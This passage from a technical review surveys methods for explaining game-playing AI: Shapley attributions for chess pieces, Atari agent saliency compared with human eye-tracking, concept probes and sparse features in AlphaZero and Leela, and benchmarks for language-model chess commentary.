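Removing one piece at a time also fails when two pieces do the same job. Spinnato (2025), in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, deals with this by using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the contributors. Imagine a board with only the two kings, and add the other pieces one by one in a random order. Each piece gets credit for the change in the engine's evaluation when it arrives, and its final score is the average over all the orders:

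φ(*i*) = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] · [*f*(*S* with *i*) − *f*(*S*)].

Here *n* is the number of pieces other than kings, *S* runs over every set of pieces that leaves out piece *i*, and *f* is the engine's estimate of White's chance of winning. If either of two guards is enough to make a mate work, whichever is added first gets all the credit, so each gets half on average.

Spinnato's simplest example has two white rooks against a black queen, with White to move and the chances even at 0.50. With only the kings and the queen on the board, White's chance is 0.017, so adding the queen first lowers White's chance by 0.48. Adding her after one rook lowers it by about 0.70, and adding her after both rooks lowers it by 0.50. The queen's score is the average of these three drops, 0.56 in Black's favour. Each rook scores 0.28 in White's favour, so the three scores sum to zero.

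That average differs from the effect of taking the queen off the actual board, which is 0.50. Spinnato warns that the scores do not describe causal influence in the original position. This is a serious drawback when the goal is to find an agent's real reasons, though the method handles redundancy well because it considers many boards that the engine never faced.

Some of those boards are illegal. In such cases Spinnato switches the side to move, and if that does not help, counts the position as a draw. Switching sides can greatly change the evaluation of a sharp position, since an attack that wins if White moves first may fail if Black does. The number of boards also doubles with each extra piece. An exact calculation takes about five minutes with fourteen pieces besides the kings, which rules it out for most middlegames. Kings still get no score, even in a position from a game between Khismatullin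 and Eljanov where the best move was a king move.

Unlike SARFA, the method explains how good a position is, not why the engine chose a move. Spinnato did not score it against experts or test it on players. He does use chess knowledge informally to judge the results. For example, he considers it correct that a bishop gets more credit than a knight in an open endgame, where bishops are generally stronger. But if the engine wrongly preferred the knight, a faithful method would have to give the knight more credit.

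A single expert map of piece importance cannot closely match two engines that weigh the pieces differently. In one example, Spinnato ran Stockfish and Leela on a critical position from a game between Stockfish and AlphaZero. Both engines preferred White, but Stockfish gave a white rook on f6 much more weight than the black queen on h8, while Leela gave the two about the same weight. The weights describe how each engine evaluated the position, and the engines might still choose the same move.

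The decisive position often arises only deeper in the search, so *PVCFA* (Molinari, 2023) builds saliency maps along a chosen line of play instead of for the current move alone. In the queen sacrifice, that could show the bishop's role when the rook gives mate on h5. Molinari used the same puzzles as Puri and colleagues, according to the *PVCFA* code page, and argues that the maps carry more information than SARFA's. They do cover more moves, but they leave out the many other lines the engine examined to reject other moves.

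### From marked pieces to written claims

*Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) applies the same idea to chess commentary written by language models. The benchmark breaks an expert's notes into short, separate claims and checks how many of them a model's commentary covers. Seventy-five of the positions come from six games in Irving Chernev's *Logical Chess*, a teaching book that comments on every move, and others come from expert analysis of elite games. Of the 325 positions and moves in the benchmark, 125 have expert claims to compare against. For the rest, the benchmark measures only factual correctness and the assessment of move quality.

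Scoring coverage separately from correctness avoids one weakness of tests that use marked pieces. A model loses no credit for a true claim that the expert left out, whereas SARFA's test always counts a high score for an unmarked piece as an error. But people played the textbook games, and the language model comments on them. Its remarks could be true and closely match Chernev's, yet contain nothing about how a chess program chooses its moves.

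*Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) describes in words the strategies behind engines' suggested moves and proposes a framework for evaluating the descriptions objectively. Researchers can test such descriptions by changing the position and running the engine again, which they can't do with a master's notes on an old game. For example, if a description attributes a move to a weak pawn on c6, a researcher can strengthen the pawn and see whether the engine still plays the move.

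## Human gaze compared with the attention of Atari agents

A person and a neural network can both play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen, which removes one difference between chess players and chess engines. Researchers have recorded people's eye movements during these games for far longer than in any of the chess experiments.

### Eye tracking with a game that waits

The main collection of gaze recordings is *Atari-HEAD* (Zhang, Walshe and colleagues, 2019). Four people played 20 games for a total of 117 hours while an eye tracker took 328 million usable samples.

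Atari games normally run at 60 frames a second, which is too fast for this purpose. People take 250 to 300 milliseconds to react, so each recorded key press is a response to a frame shown at least 15 frames earlier. Players also miss things at that speed. In Freeway, where the player steers a chicken across a busy road, one player was watching a red car a fifth of a second before a pink one hit the chicken.

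Zhang and colleagues therefore paused the game at every frame until the player pressed a key. Holding a key down ran it at 20 frames a second. One simple frame of Frostbite, a game of hopping between ice floes, took a single fixation and 217 milliseconds, while a complicated one took a series of eye movements and 1,158 milliseconds. The players were amateurs who knew the games, but with time to look they roughly matched or beat the world record in eight of them. Their gaze is therefore a reasonable map of where experts look, though it comes from few people. *Estimating Central, Peripheral, and Temporal Visual Contributions to Human Decision Making* (Krauss and Yairi, 2026) notes that each game has recordings from only one to three of the four players.

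Agents make mistakes that these players did not, and so reach situations that are not in the recordings. To compare human gaze with agent attention on those frames, researchers predict where a person would have looked, as Le Louedec and colleagues did for chess. For each Atari game, they train a separate network that takes four consecutive frames as input.

### Two ways to score a match

In *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used these networks to compare people with agents in six games: Breakout, Freeway, Frostbite, Ms. Pac-Man, Montezuma's Revenge and Seaquest. They trained 540 agents with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method (learning by trial and error from rewards).

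The agent's "attention" here is a saliency map made by blurring. The program blurs the area around one pixel and measures how far this moves the numbers that the network computes for the possible actions, just before it turns them into probabilities. If *u*(*I*) is that list of numbers for the original image and *u*(*I*′) the list for the blurred one, the pixel's score is

S = ½ ‖*u*(*I*) − *u*(*I*′)‖².

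Like the older methods that Puri and colleagues compared with SARFA, the formula counts changes that affect every action equally and so do not alter which action the agent chooses.

For each game, Guo and colleagues took 100 frames from a trained agent's play and scored the match between the agent's map and the predicted human map in two ways. The first score is an ordinary correlation. The second is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, where *Q* is the human map, *P* is the agent's map, each adds up to 1, and the sum runs over all pixels *i*:

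KL = Σ *Q*(*i*) ln(*Q*(*i*) / *P*(*i*)).

A lower divergence means a closer match. A made-up frame of Breakout, a game in which the player bats a ball at a wall of bricks, shows how the two scores differ. The middle columns give the share of each map that falls on each object.

| | Ball | Paddle | Bricks | Lives counter | Correlation | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
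| Agent that also uses the bricks | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Agent that neglects the paddle | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.59 | 1.61 |

Correlation lowers both agents' scores by about the same amount. The divergence is four times as high for the agent that neglects the paddle, because *Q* multiplies every term and objects that people ignore add nothing to the sum. The other agent's divergence still rises slightly, because the weight on the bricks is taken from the ball and the paddle.

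That asymmetry suits gaze data. An eye tracker records overt attention, which is where a person looks. People also use covert attention to follow something out of the corner of an eye, or keep it in mind, without looking at it. An object that drew no gaze may still have mattered to the player, so it would be unfair to mark an agent down for using it. Guo and colleagues also assume the converse, that anything a person looks at is important. This assumption is less safe, because people sometimes look at a thing and decide it doesn't matter.

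### Similarity over the course of training

The average correlation between the agents' maps and the human maps rose from 0.170 before training to 0.320 after it. Guo and colleagues also saved each agent at ten points during training and found that its similarity to human gaze correlated with its game score, with an average correlation of 0.813 across five games. They left Montezuma's Revenge out of this average because the agents never scored in it.

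As controls, the researchers replaced the human map with a map of motion between frames and with a map of low-level features such as colour and brightness. The table shows how closely similarity to each kind of map tracked game score.

| Game | Human gaze | Motion | Low-level features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.66 | 0.64 | −0.66 |
| Freeway | 0.88 | 0.77 | −0.08 |
| Frostbite | 0.79 | −0.09 | 0.69 |
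| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.91 | 0.82 | −0.59 |
| Seaquest | 0.82 | −0.12 | −0.65 |
| Average | 0.81 | 0.40 | −0.26 |

Gaze did best in every game, but the motion map was close behind in Breakout, Freeway and Ms. Pac-Man. In those games, the agents' attention may have become more human-like largely because they learned to respond to moving objects. The evidence favoring gaze over motion comes mainly from Frostbite and Seaquest, and the Frostbite result is less certain. When Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with recorded fixations on frames from human play, the share of fixated points that the agent's map also marked fell as Frostbite scores rose, though this correlation (−0.46) was weak enough that it could be due to chance. The correlations in the other four games remained positive, from 0.58 to 0.88.

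A more basic problem with the 0.813 correlation is that scores rise during training, so they will correlate with anything else that rises during training, even if it has nothing to do with playing well. A comparison of finished agents is less open to this objection. Guo and colleagues compared agents from six other learning algorithms and found that those with higher scores tended to match human gaze better, with an average correlation of 0.631. The correlation for Frostbite was again weak, at 0.298.

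The results for untrained networks are a reason for caution about the method. These networks have random weights and have learned nothing about the game, yet they already had more than half of the final similarity to human gaze. Guo and colleagues attribute this to a sensitivity to eye-catching features. The blurring may also contribute, because blurring a patch of plain background leaves the image unchanged, so the patch scores zero for any network. All the weight therefore falls on or near objects, where people also look.

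Even a correlation of 0.320 is modest, since the human maps then account for about a tenth of the variation in the agents' maps. For scale, Zhang and colleagues report that plain motion maps correlate with recorded gaze at 0.07 to 0.21, depending on the game, and that their gaze-prediction networks reach 0.45 to 0.70. The 0.320 figure may somewhat understate the agreement, because blurring produces broad patches, while human gaze is concentrated in small spots.

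### Near and distant rewards

Guo and colleagues also varied the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count in reinforcement learning. A reward *t* steps away counts for γ^*t* of its value. A reward 100 steps away is worth almost nothing with γ = 0.9, keeps 37% of its value with the usual γ = 0.99, and keeps 99% with γ = 0.9999.

On average, the agents' maps were most like human gaze at γ = 0.9. In Breakout, the map of an agent trained with that value centred on the ball. At 0.9999, the map centred on the lives counter (or the score, according to an appendix caption), and at 0.99 it covered both. In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that must surface for air before its oxygen runs out. With γ = 0.9, the map highlighted an enemy approaching from the left, as the human map did. With higher values, it also highlighted the oxygen bar.

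People rarely look at things like the oxygen bar. Guo and colleagues suggest that this is because a player can remember roughly how much oxygen is left and check the bar now and then, whereas an agent that sees only the last few frames has to read it off the screen each time. The oxygen may matter just as much to the player, but most of that attention is covert, meaning that the player attends to it without looking at it. If so, a saliency map that correctly marked the oxygen bar as important to the agent would match human gaze less well for doing so.

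The Seaquest agent trained with γ = 0.9 scored 15% higher than the default one, and in Ms. Pac-Man the gain was 18%. The agents with the highest scores were not always the ones whose attention best matched human gaze. In Seaquest, the match was closest at γ = 0.5, and in Montezuma's Revenge it was closest at γ = 0.99, although those agents never scored.

### Bad perception and bad policy

The most practical use Guo and colleagues propose for human gaze is to diagnose an agent's mistakes. An agent might fail because it missed something important, which they call bad perception, or because it chose badly despite using the right information, which they call bad policy. They collected 100 frames per game from just before an agent lost a life, leaving out Freeway because the agents played it almost perfectly. If the agent's attention matched human gaze less closely in these frames than in ordinary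 ones, they took this as a sign of bad perception, and they attributed the failure to bad policy if the match was closer.

In one Breakout frame, the agent's attention map did not mark the ball. In another, the map marked the ball, but the agent still failed to reach it in time, although it could have. In Montezuma's Revenge, in which an explorer has to dodge enemies and climb ladders, the match between human gaze and the agent's attention was clearly worse before a failure. In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, the match was better before a failure. One Ms. Pac-Man agent ran into a ghost that its map had marked.

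Danger could produce the same pattern without any fault in the policy. When an enemy is about to touch the player's character, people look at the few pixels where this is happening, and blurring them is likely to change the output of almost any competent network. The match would then improve in every dangerous frame, including those the agent survives. Guo and colleagues also tested the agents on late stages of the games that only the human players had reached, and the match improved there too in Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest. They suspect that the danger in those frames was responsible. Comparing fatal frames with equally dangerous ones that the agent survived would help to show whether danger or a fault in the policy explains the pattern.

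The predictions of human gaze are also least certain in these frames. The gaze networks learned from recordings of skilled players, which contain mostly good situations. Even on human play, where the researchers tested them, the networks' predictions had an average correlation of 0.562 with real gaze. Guo and colleagues report the worst predictions for Montezuma's Revenge (0.447) and the best for Ms. Pac-Man (0.666). Zhang and colleagues report nearly the opposite, with 0.683 for Montezuma's Revenge and 0.453 for Ms. Pac-Man, so one of the papers may have swapped the two labels. If Guo and colleagues' labels are correct, the clearest case of bad perception comes from the game with the least reliable predictions of human gaze.

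The late-stage frames offer some more specific evidence. In Montezuma's Revenge, the human map highlighted a fire beacon that the agents had never encountered, while the agents' map highlighted a familiar skull. Guo and colleagues' explanation is that the agents had not learned to respond to the beacon. This is plausible and easy to test by removing the beacon.

### Judging the agent or judging the map

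All of these conclusions assume that the saliency maps are accurate. In the notation used for chess, Guo and colleagues measured the match between experts and explanation (a), assumed the explanation was faithful (x), and inferred how closely the agent's real reasons resemble the experts' (b). If the blurring method had missed the agent's reliance on the ball, they would have wrongly concluded that an agent following the ball had bad perception.

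Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019) had earlier made the opposite assumption in *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*. They built agents with an extra layer that weights different parts of the screen, then scored the resulting maps against the Atari-HEAD recordings as "ground truth", treating a poor score as evidence against the map. No design was clearly best across games and measures. Each design was also a different agent, so a poor score could have come from a bad map or from an accurate map of an agent with unusual reasons.

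A match with gaze cannot support both kinds of conclusion at once. A match of 0.320 supports neither very firmly, because under the correlation bound, b would have to be above about 0.95 to guarantee that the map is even slightly faithful. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that saliency maps are better for suggesting hypotheses than for proving causes, and they recommend their comparison as a way to find frames worth investigating. Other researchers have made the same criticism of saliency maps through experiments that altered the game.

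Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, checked saliency maps without a human reference. They trained Breakout agents with four algorithms and added up the saliency on each object. About 60% of it fell on the bricks for DQN and QR-DQN, compared with about 20% for PPO and A2C. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the performance of the DQN and QR-DQN agents collapsed almost completely, while the others played as before. Changing the wall or the score display made no difference to any of the agents.

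The maps were therefore right about the bricks. Judging them by their similarity to human gaze would have lowered their rating, because the human map that Guo and colleagues show for Breakout highlights the ball and the paddle. Similarity to human gaze would also have been a poor guide to how well the agents played the normal game, in which QR-DQN scored about as highly as PPO and A2C.

In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) compared human gaze in a pattern-completion task with language models' attention heads, the components that select which earlier words to draw on. Removing the heads that best matched human gaze did less damage, on average, than removing heads picked at random.

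### Attention away from the gaze

How much do players use that they are not looking at? Krauss and Yairi's 2026 study estimates this by training networks to predict the players' next action in the 20 Atari-HEAD games. Some of the networks saw the whole screen, and others only the area within about six degrees of the player's gaze. Hiding the rest of the screen cut the networks' lead over simply guessing the commonest action by 35 to 44%. Leaving out the information about where the player was looking, while showing the whole screen, cut it by only 2 to 3%. (These are medians, and the games varied a good deal.)

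The result suggests that a gaze map omits much of what players rely on, but the result is not a direct measure of covert attention. A network can predict an action from pixels that the player never used, and a player may remember an object they looked at a second earlier. Krauss and Yairi acknowledge that such leaks between sources of information affect their percentages.

In an earlier study, *Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning*, Krauss and Yairi (2025) tried to build a fuller map of human attention from gameplay. One network hides most of the screen's features, and a second predicts the player's action from what remains. The two train together, so the first learns to keep the features most useful for predicting the action. The researchers trained the networks on human play and, separately, on the play of strong agents, in six games.

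They then compared the maps with predicted gaze, combined over about three seconds to allow for short-term memory, on a scale where a map that covers the screen at random scores 1. The human maps averaged 3.75 and the agent maps 3.25, a difference that chance could explain. The order varied by game, and in Space Invaders the agent map matched human gaze better than the human map did, at 3.98 against 3.34.

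A map that marked only the middle of the screen scored 2.92 on average. In Enduro, a racing game in which players mostly watch the road ahead, it scored 5.05, compared with 3.36 for the human map. A saliency method could therefore score very well in Enduro without any information about the agent. Guo and colleagues controlled for motion and low-level features, but not for players' tendency to look at the centre.

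The human map for Enduro also included the player's own car, which lay outside the area of strongest gaze. Players presumably keep track of their car, but Krauss and Yairi cannot rule out that the map includes it only because it helps to predict the action. Their last experiment gives better evidence of what gaze leaves out. They trained new agents that could see only part of the screen and scored them on a scale where random play is 0 and an agent with the full view is 1. Agents restricted to the human maps averaged 1.10, while agents restricted to the predicted gaze area averaged 0.52, although both saw about the same amount of the screen.

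### An agent that has to choose where to look

Most Atari agents receive the whole screen at once, so they "look" at it only metaphorically. In *CR-Eyes*, Lorenz, Konzack and colleagues (2026) built an agent that looks in a nearly literal sense. At each step, CR-Eyes chooses both a game action and one of 25 positions to look at. It sees only the patch of screen at that position and remembers the last four patches. Larger eye movements take more time and reduce its reward, and it can pause the game, as the Atari-HEAD players could.

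This design solves part of the problem with saliency. Anything outside the remembered patches cannot have influenced the agent's current choice through its input, so the record of where CR-Eyes looked rules out those parts of the screen as reasons for the choice. The agent may still have ignored what it saw within a patch.

The researchers tested CR-Eyes on three games. With pausing, it scored about as well as a non-expert person in Asterix and better in H.E.R.O., but less than half as well in Seaquest. For Seaquest, they also mapped where the agent looked during an episode and compared this with a map of human gaze. Over whole episodes, people looked mostly at the centre, while the agent looked mostly at the upper left, where new objects appear. The maps looked alike once the researchers cut the human episode to the length of the agent's much shorter one.

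The agent's eye movements did not follow the same order as people's. In one sequence from Asterix, the player's character was in the top left corner while the agent kept looking at an empty area to the right of the middle. The agent regularly missed approaching enemies, which people tend to anticipate. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that saliency maps alone are not enough to compare how people and agents look at a game, because similar totals can result from very different behaviour. They note that CR-Eyes has no peripheral vision, so some of the difference may come from this limit on its vision rather than from its strategy.

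## Expert concepts and ratings used to read chess networks

Chess teachers use concepts such as pins, open files and king safety, which a saliency map cannot express. Researchers can look for these concepts inside a network and ask strong players to judge the findings. However, a network may contain a concept that has no influence on its moves.

### How a probe works

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, searched for human concepts in a network that had learned chess only by playing itself. They expressed each concept as a formula that turns a position into a number. The formula for the bishop pair gives 1 if the player to move has a bishop on each colour of square, and 0 otherwise. Other formulas, such as the one for the mobility of the pieces, give a score on a scale. They took some formulas from the part of Stockfish 8 that evaluates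 positions and wrote 116 more, so the concepts reflect how programmers encoded chess knowledge, and a grandmaster might judge a concept such as king safety differently.

AlphaZero's network processes a position in 20 layers. For each layer, the researchers recorded the activity on up to 100,000 positions from human games. The activity *z* is a list of 16,384 numbers, and the probe tries to predict the concept *c* from a weighted sum of them:

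*g*(*z*) = *w* · *z* + *b*, where *w* and *b* minimise the average of (*g*(*z*) − *c*)², plus a penalty λ Σ|*w*|.

For yes-or-no concepts, another function converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1. The penalty makes the probe rely on only a few of the numbers. A more powerful probe might compute the concept from the locations of the pieces, so its success would reveal little about AlphaZero. Finally, McGrath and colleagues tested the probe on 30,000 new positions, using a score on which 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than guessing. They repeated this process for every layer and at many points during training.

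Everything a network computes follows from its input, so it cannot add information to a position. A higher score in a later layer therefore means that the network has put the information into a form that can be extracted with a simple formula. For comparison, the researchers probed the raw input and a network with random weights, and many concepts scored poorly in both. In the trained network, scores typically began to rise after about 32,000 of the million training steps, and they rose with depth until around the tenth layer. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), a longer version of the study, reports that by that layer a probe could account for more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score.

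Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, also judged AlphaZero's progress by studying games between versions saved at different points in training. He did this before seeing the other results. He thought that the version at 32,000 training steps had learned what the pieces were worth, and that the version at 64,000 had improved mainly in king safety. This roughly matched a separate analysis in which McGrath and colleagues predicted the network's evaluations from a handful of concepts. Material became a useful predictor first, while king safety and mobility gained most of their weight later. The agreement makes both findings more believable, but they describe how AlphaZero's play developed, not why it chose any particular move.

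### Readable concepts and used concepts

McGrath and colleagues state that their probes measure correlation, not causation. A probe may detect something that tends to accompany the concept instead of the concept itself. Kings are usually safer once the queens are off the board, so a probe for king safety might do fairly well by detecting queens. Even if the network represents the concept, later layers may not use it.

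A probe's errors can also be informative. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where their probe for Stockfish's overall score was furthest off. In all 12 of those where the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, Black's queen was open to capture. Their explanation is that Stockfish's evaluation formula can ignore a capture in progress because its search will play out the exchange, whereas AlphaZero's search may stop partway through, so its network has to account for the capture. If that is right, the probe's scores differed from Stockfish's in these positions because the two programs divide the work differently between evaluation and search.

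Pálsson and Björnsson (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, tested whether the concepts that probes read most easily are the ones that matter most to a program's play. They retrained Stockfish's evaluation network six times, each time leaving out every training position that contained a certain concept. Each retrained version then played 9,000 games against the normal one. The version trained without positions where only one side had a queen was 31.6 rating points weaker. Leaving out positions where only one side had a pair of bishops lowered the rating by 21.7 points, and doing the same for a pair of knights lowered it by 10.0. Leaving out positions with exactly five pawns on dark squares, a concept invented to be useless, lowered it by 1.8, which could be chance.

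The accuracy of linear probes on the normal network correlated with these losses at 0.69, and that of small neural-network probes at 0.73. The bishop pair and the knight pair had nearly identical probe scores, although the bishop pair was worth about twice as many rating points. The losses correlated more strongly, at 0.92, with how far a neural-network probe's accuracy fell when the network had trained without the concept.

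With only six concepts, all these correlations are rough. For the correlation of 0.69, the usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.28 to 0.96. The two pairs are more convincing evidence, since one clear case is enough to show that equal readability does not guarantee equal importance. The rating loss also reflects how much a lesson helped over thousands of games rather than the reason for any one move, so a concept worth few points overall could still decide a particular move.

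### Do deep layers become alien?

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) draw a bolder conclusion from probes of a network with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without search. They tested six concepts: knight outposts, open files and diagonals, control of the centre, pawn play in the centre, pawn advances on the left side of the board, and pawn advances on the right. They took labelled positions from an existing test suite for ordinary chess and added 240 positions, 40 for each concept, from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start and so makes memorised openings useless. Players rated above 2200 annotated the Chess960 positions.

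On ordinary chess, the best probes were right about 77–86% of the time, depending on the concept. Accuracy peaked in the early layers, at up to about 85%, and had usually fallen to 50–65% by layer 15 of 18 (guessing would give 50%). Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the early layers represent chess much as people do, while the deeper layers "drift toward alien representations" that win games.

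Another possibility is that the deep layers still hold the concepts in a form that the probes miss. Pálsson and Björnsson showed that this can happen. They trained a network to compress a description of the board from 768 numbers into 32 and then rebuild it, which it did almost perfectly. As training went on, a linear probe on the 32 numbers got worse at detecting whether White had a queen. The 32 numbers still held that information, because the network could rebuild the board from them alone and a neural-network probe could still detect the queen.

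Two of Lomasov and colleagues' three probes were linear. They also read activity at only one of 79 places in the network's input sequence, the one the network uses to compute its estimate for the chosen move. The rest of the sequence contains the board description, where a knight outpost might well remain easy to read.

Their third probe, a small neural network that read the whole sequence, should have met both objections. But it did worst even where the concepts were easiest to find, scoring 67% on pawn play in the centre when the best linear probe scored 86%. It can copy a linear probe if it puts all its weight on one place in the sequence and its other parameters are set suitably. The low score must therefore come from how it was fitted, perhaps on too few examples, so its failure in deep layers is weak evidence that a concept is absent.

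A concept may also become harder to detect because the network has already used it. In well-trained AlphaZero networks, Stockfish's measure of material was harder to read in the later layers. The longer version of McGrath and colleagues' study suggests that the network had either used the information and discarded it or stored it in a more complicated form. AlphaZero's evaluations still reflected material, since the piece values that best predicted them had settled close to the ones in chess books. A network that reasoned exactly like a grandmaster might show the same decline, because its last layers only have to produce an answer.

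Even the high scores in early layers are hard to interpret. Lomasov and colleagues did not probe a network with random weights, so some of the accuracy may come from the board input, which only a few layers have processed at that point. Their probes also used activity associated with the move the network chose. If the network usually pushes a pawn in positions labelled as pawn advances, a probe could score well by detecting which piece moves.

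The Chess960 results have a similar problem. Lomasov and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy on Chess960 to memorised patterns and put the drop at 10 to 20%, but in their figures, probes trained on ordinary chess lost between about 1.5 and 12 percentage points. Like the network, the probes had learned from ordinary positions, so they may have relied on cues that Chess960 removes. Probes trained only on Chess960 often did even worse, possibly because they had about 32 examples of each concept.

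The measurements support the claim that these concepts are harder for simple probes to detect in deep layers, but the word "alien" requires evidence that the concepts no longer contribute to the choice of move. Researchers could test this by removing a concept from an early layer, such as the outpost concept at layer 5. If the network's moves in outpost positions changed, the concept would contribute to those moves even if no probe could find it at layer 15.

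### Features that players can name

Probing finds only the concepts that researchers thought to look for. They can instead use a second network to extract sparse features, then work out what each one represents. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this for Leela's policy network in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. They trained simpler modules to imitate each part of every layer. Each module has 16,384 features, of which only 30 are active on any one square.

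Three players, with chess ratings of over 2100, over 2000 and over 1000, scored samples of features from 1 to 5 on how consistently each feature responded to one kind of thing and how complex that thing was. The two kinds of sparse feature averaged 4.15 and 3.73 for consistency, compared with 2.05 for the network's neurons. These scores count against Cammarata's view that researchers can simply study the neurons, at least for this network and this way of judging. They measure how well people understand a feature, but they don't show whether Leela depends on it.

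Lin and colleagues also checked some of their feature names against chess rules. For a feature they named "opponent's knight", a program could find every square with an opposing knight and compare those squares with the ones where the feature was active. Precision is the share of the feature's active squares that fit the rule, and recall is the share of squares fitting the rule where the feature is active.

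| What the feature seems to detect | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| An opposing knight | 100% | 100% |
| A square that the player's bishop can reach | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| A square that an opposing rook defends along its row | 99.3% | 23.8% |
| A possible exchange of queens | 74.6% | 49.5% |
| A square where the player's queen or rook can give mate | 64.5% | 75.2% |
| A check that costs the player a rook or queen | 71.5% | 11.6% |

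When the rook feature is active, its name almost always applies, but the feature is inactive in three-quarters of the cases that the name covers. Lin and colleagues think such features often respond to a narrower pattern than the rule describes, and that other features cover the remaining cases. If so, the expert's term is accurate but too broad. Precision is lowest for the tactical features, which would also be the most useful for explaining a move.

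The rule checks make these names more trustworthy than labels that researchers assign by eye. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) report features for forks, pins and other tactics in Maia-3, a network trained to predict human moves. They labelled the features themselves and call the results preliminary, but they annotated the first 20 features from each layer, in arbitrary order, which represents the typical feature better than a hand-picked list. Human concepts are less surprising in a network that learned from human games. In the opposite direction, from network to human, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes how four leading grandmasters studied concepts drawn from AlphaZero.

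### The mate in one that Leela rated second

Lin and colleagues then used their features to investigate a mistake by Leela's network. White can checkmate at once by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen (Qxh7+). White's bishop on d3 protects the queen, and Black's rook on f7 cannot recapture because Black's knight on g7 blocks it. The network solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles without search, but here it gave Qxh7+ a probability of only 28.8%. Its top move, at 35.8%, was fxg7+, which captures the knight with a pawn. It gave 26.1% to Qxd7, another queen capture.

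Part of the network's computation matched what a chess teacher would say. Three features carried information about the bishop from d3 to h7, and cutting that connection reduced the probability of the mate from 28.8% to 23.4%. Reversing the features' effect, a stronger intervention, reduced it to 0.7%. Copying the feature for the rook's defence from g7 to h7, as if the rook protected the pawn, reduced it to 9.3%. The network therefore took account of both the bishop's protection and the rook's inability to recapture.

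A white pawn on g2 caused the mistake, though it has nothing to do with the mate. The table shows the probabilities after Lin and colleagues removed the pawn, and after they left it on the board but switched off the feature that detects it.

| Move | Original position | Pawn removed | Pawn feature off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qxh7+ (mate) | 28.8% | 91.7% | 90.6% |
| fxg7+ | 35.8% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Qxd7 | 26.1% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

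Lin and colleagues attribute this to the network overrating defensive concerns. The pawn protects White's queen on h3 and shields the king, and they suggest that this apparent security made the network less sensitive to an immediate win. When they switched off the pawn feature, a feature linked to queen exchanges fell by 37%. They interpret this as the network now treating the queen as unprotected and favouring moving it.

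The later steps of this account have much less support than the first. Reversing the effect of the queen-exchange feature raised the probability of the mate by only 3.6 percentage points, while the table shows a jump of more than 60. Copying a feature for threats from Black's rook onto g7 lowered the probability of fxg7+ by about 3 points. An unprotected queen also doesn't explain why Qxd7 almost disappeared, since that move takes the queen off h3 too.

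The network's raw scores, from which it computes the probabilities, suggest that the pawn had been lowering the mate's score and raising the scores of the two rival moves. When the pawn was removed, the mate's score rose, which alone would have brought its probability to about 66%. The rivals' scores also fell sharply, which alone would have brought the mate's probability to about 73%. It is well established that the pawn caused the mistake, because changing the board and changing the network had nearly the same effect, but why it did so is less certain.

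An expert explaining the best move would mention the queen, the bishop and perhaps the blocked rook, but not the g2 pawn. By the causal definition, that pawn is a reason for the network's preference for fxg7+, because removing it changes the preference. A faithful explanation of the mistake would have to include the pawn, and would lose credit for doing so if researchers scored the explanation against an expert's account of the mate.

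The same experts' vocabulary still helped the investigation. Without words such as "defends" and "exchange", the researchers would have had only numbered features and no idea which ones to alter.

### Experts judging written explanations

Language models can produce explanations in ordinary prose, which strong players can assess directly. The benchmark *Hallucinations on the Board* splits commentary into separate claims and checks them with an automatic judge that has access to chess tools. Four players with Lichess blitz ratings between 1800 and 2200 reviewed the judge's verdicts on 50 claims. Each player agreed with at least 83% of its rejections but with between 14% and 57% of its acceptances, so the judge misses many errors that players notice.

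Two of the players also marked which expert ideas appeared in 25 commentaries. Their coverage scores correlated with the judge's at 0.73 and 0.75, and with each other at 0.84. The judge is therefore reasonably good at ranking commentaries by coverage, although it gives lower scores than people do.

By this measure, the models were often wrong about chess. GPT-5.4 made errors in 22% of its checkable statements without chess tools and in 9% with them. No model covered more than about 58% of the experts' ideas. An older automatic judge without chess tools failed to distinguish true commentary from false. It gave high relevance scores to a third of the commentaries in which at least half the checkable statements were wrong.

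These are good tests for a chess teacher, but they do not test faithfulness, because the models commented on moves they were given rather than moves they chose.

Human commentary can be a misleading standard for explanations of an engine's moves. *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) criticises generated game commentary for dwelling on evaluation changes of 0.1 to 0.3 pawns, which human commentators ignore, and for missing sacrifices and quiet winning moves. This criticism is fair for commentary on human games, but a difference of 0.1 might be the whole reason an engine chose a move.

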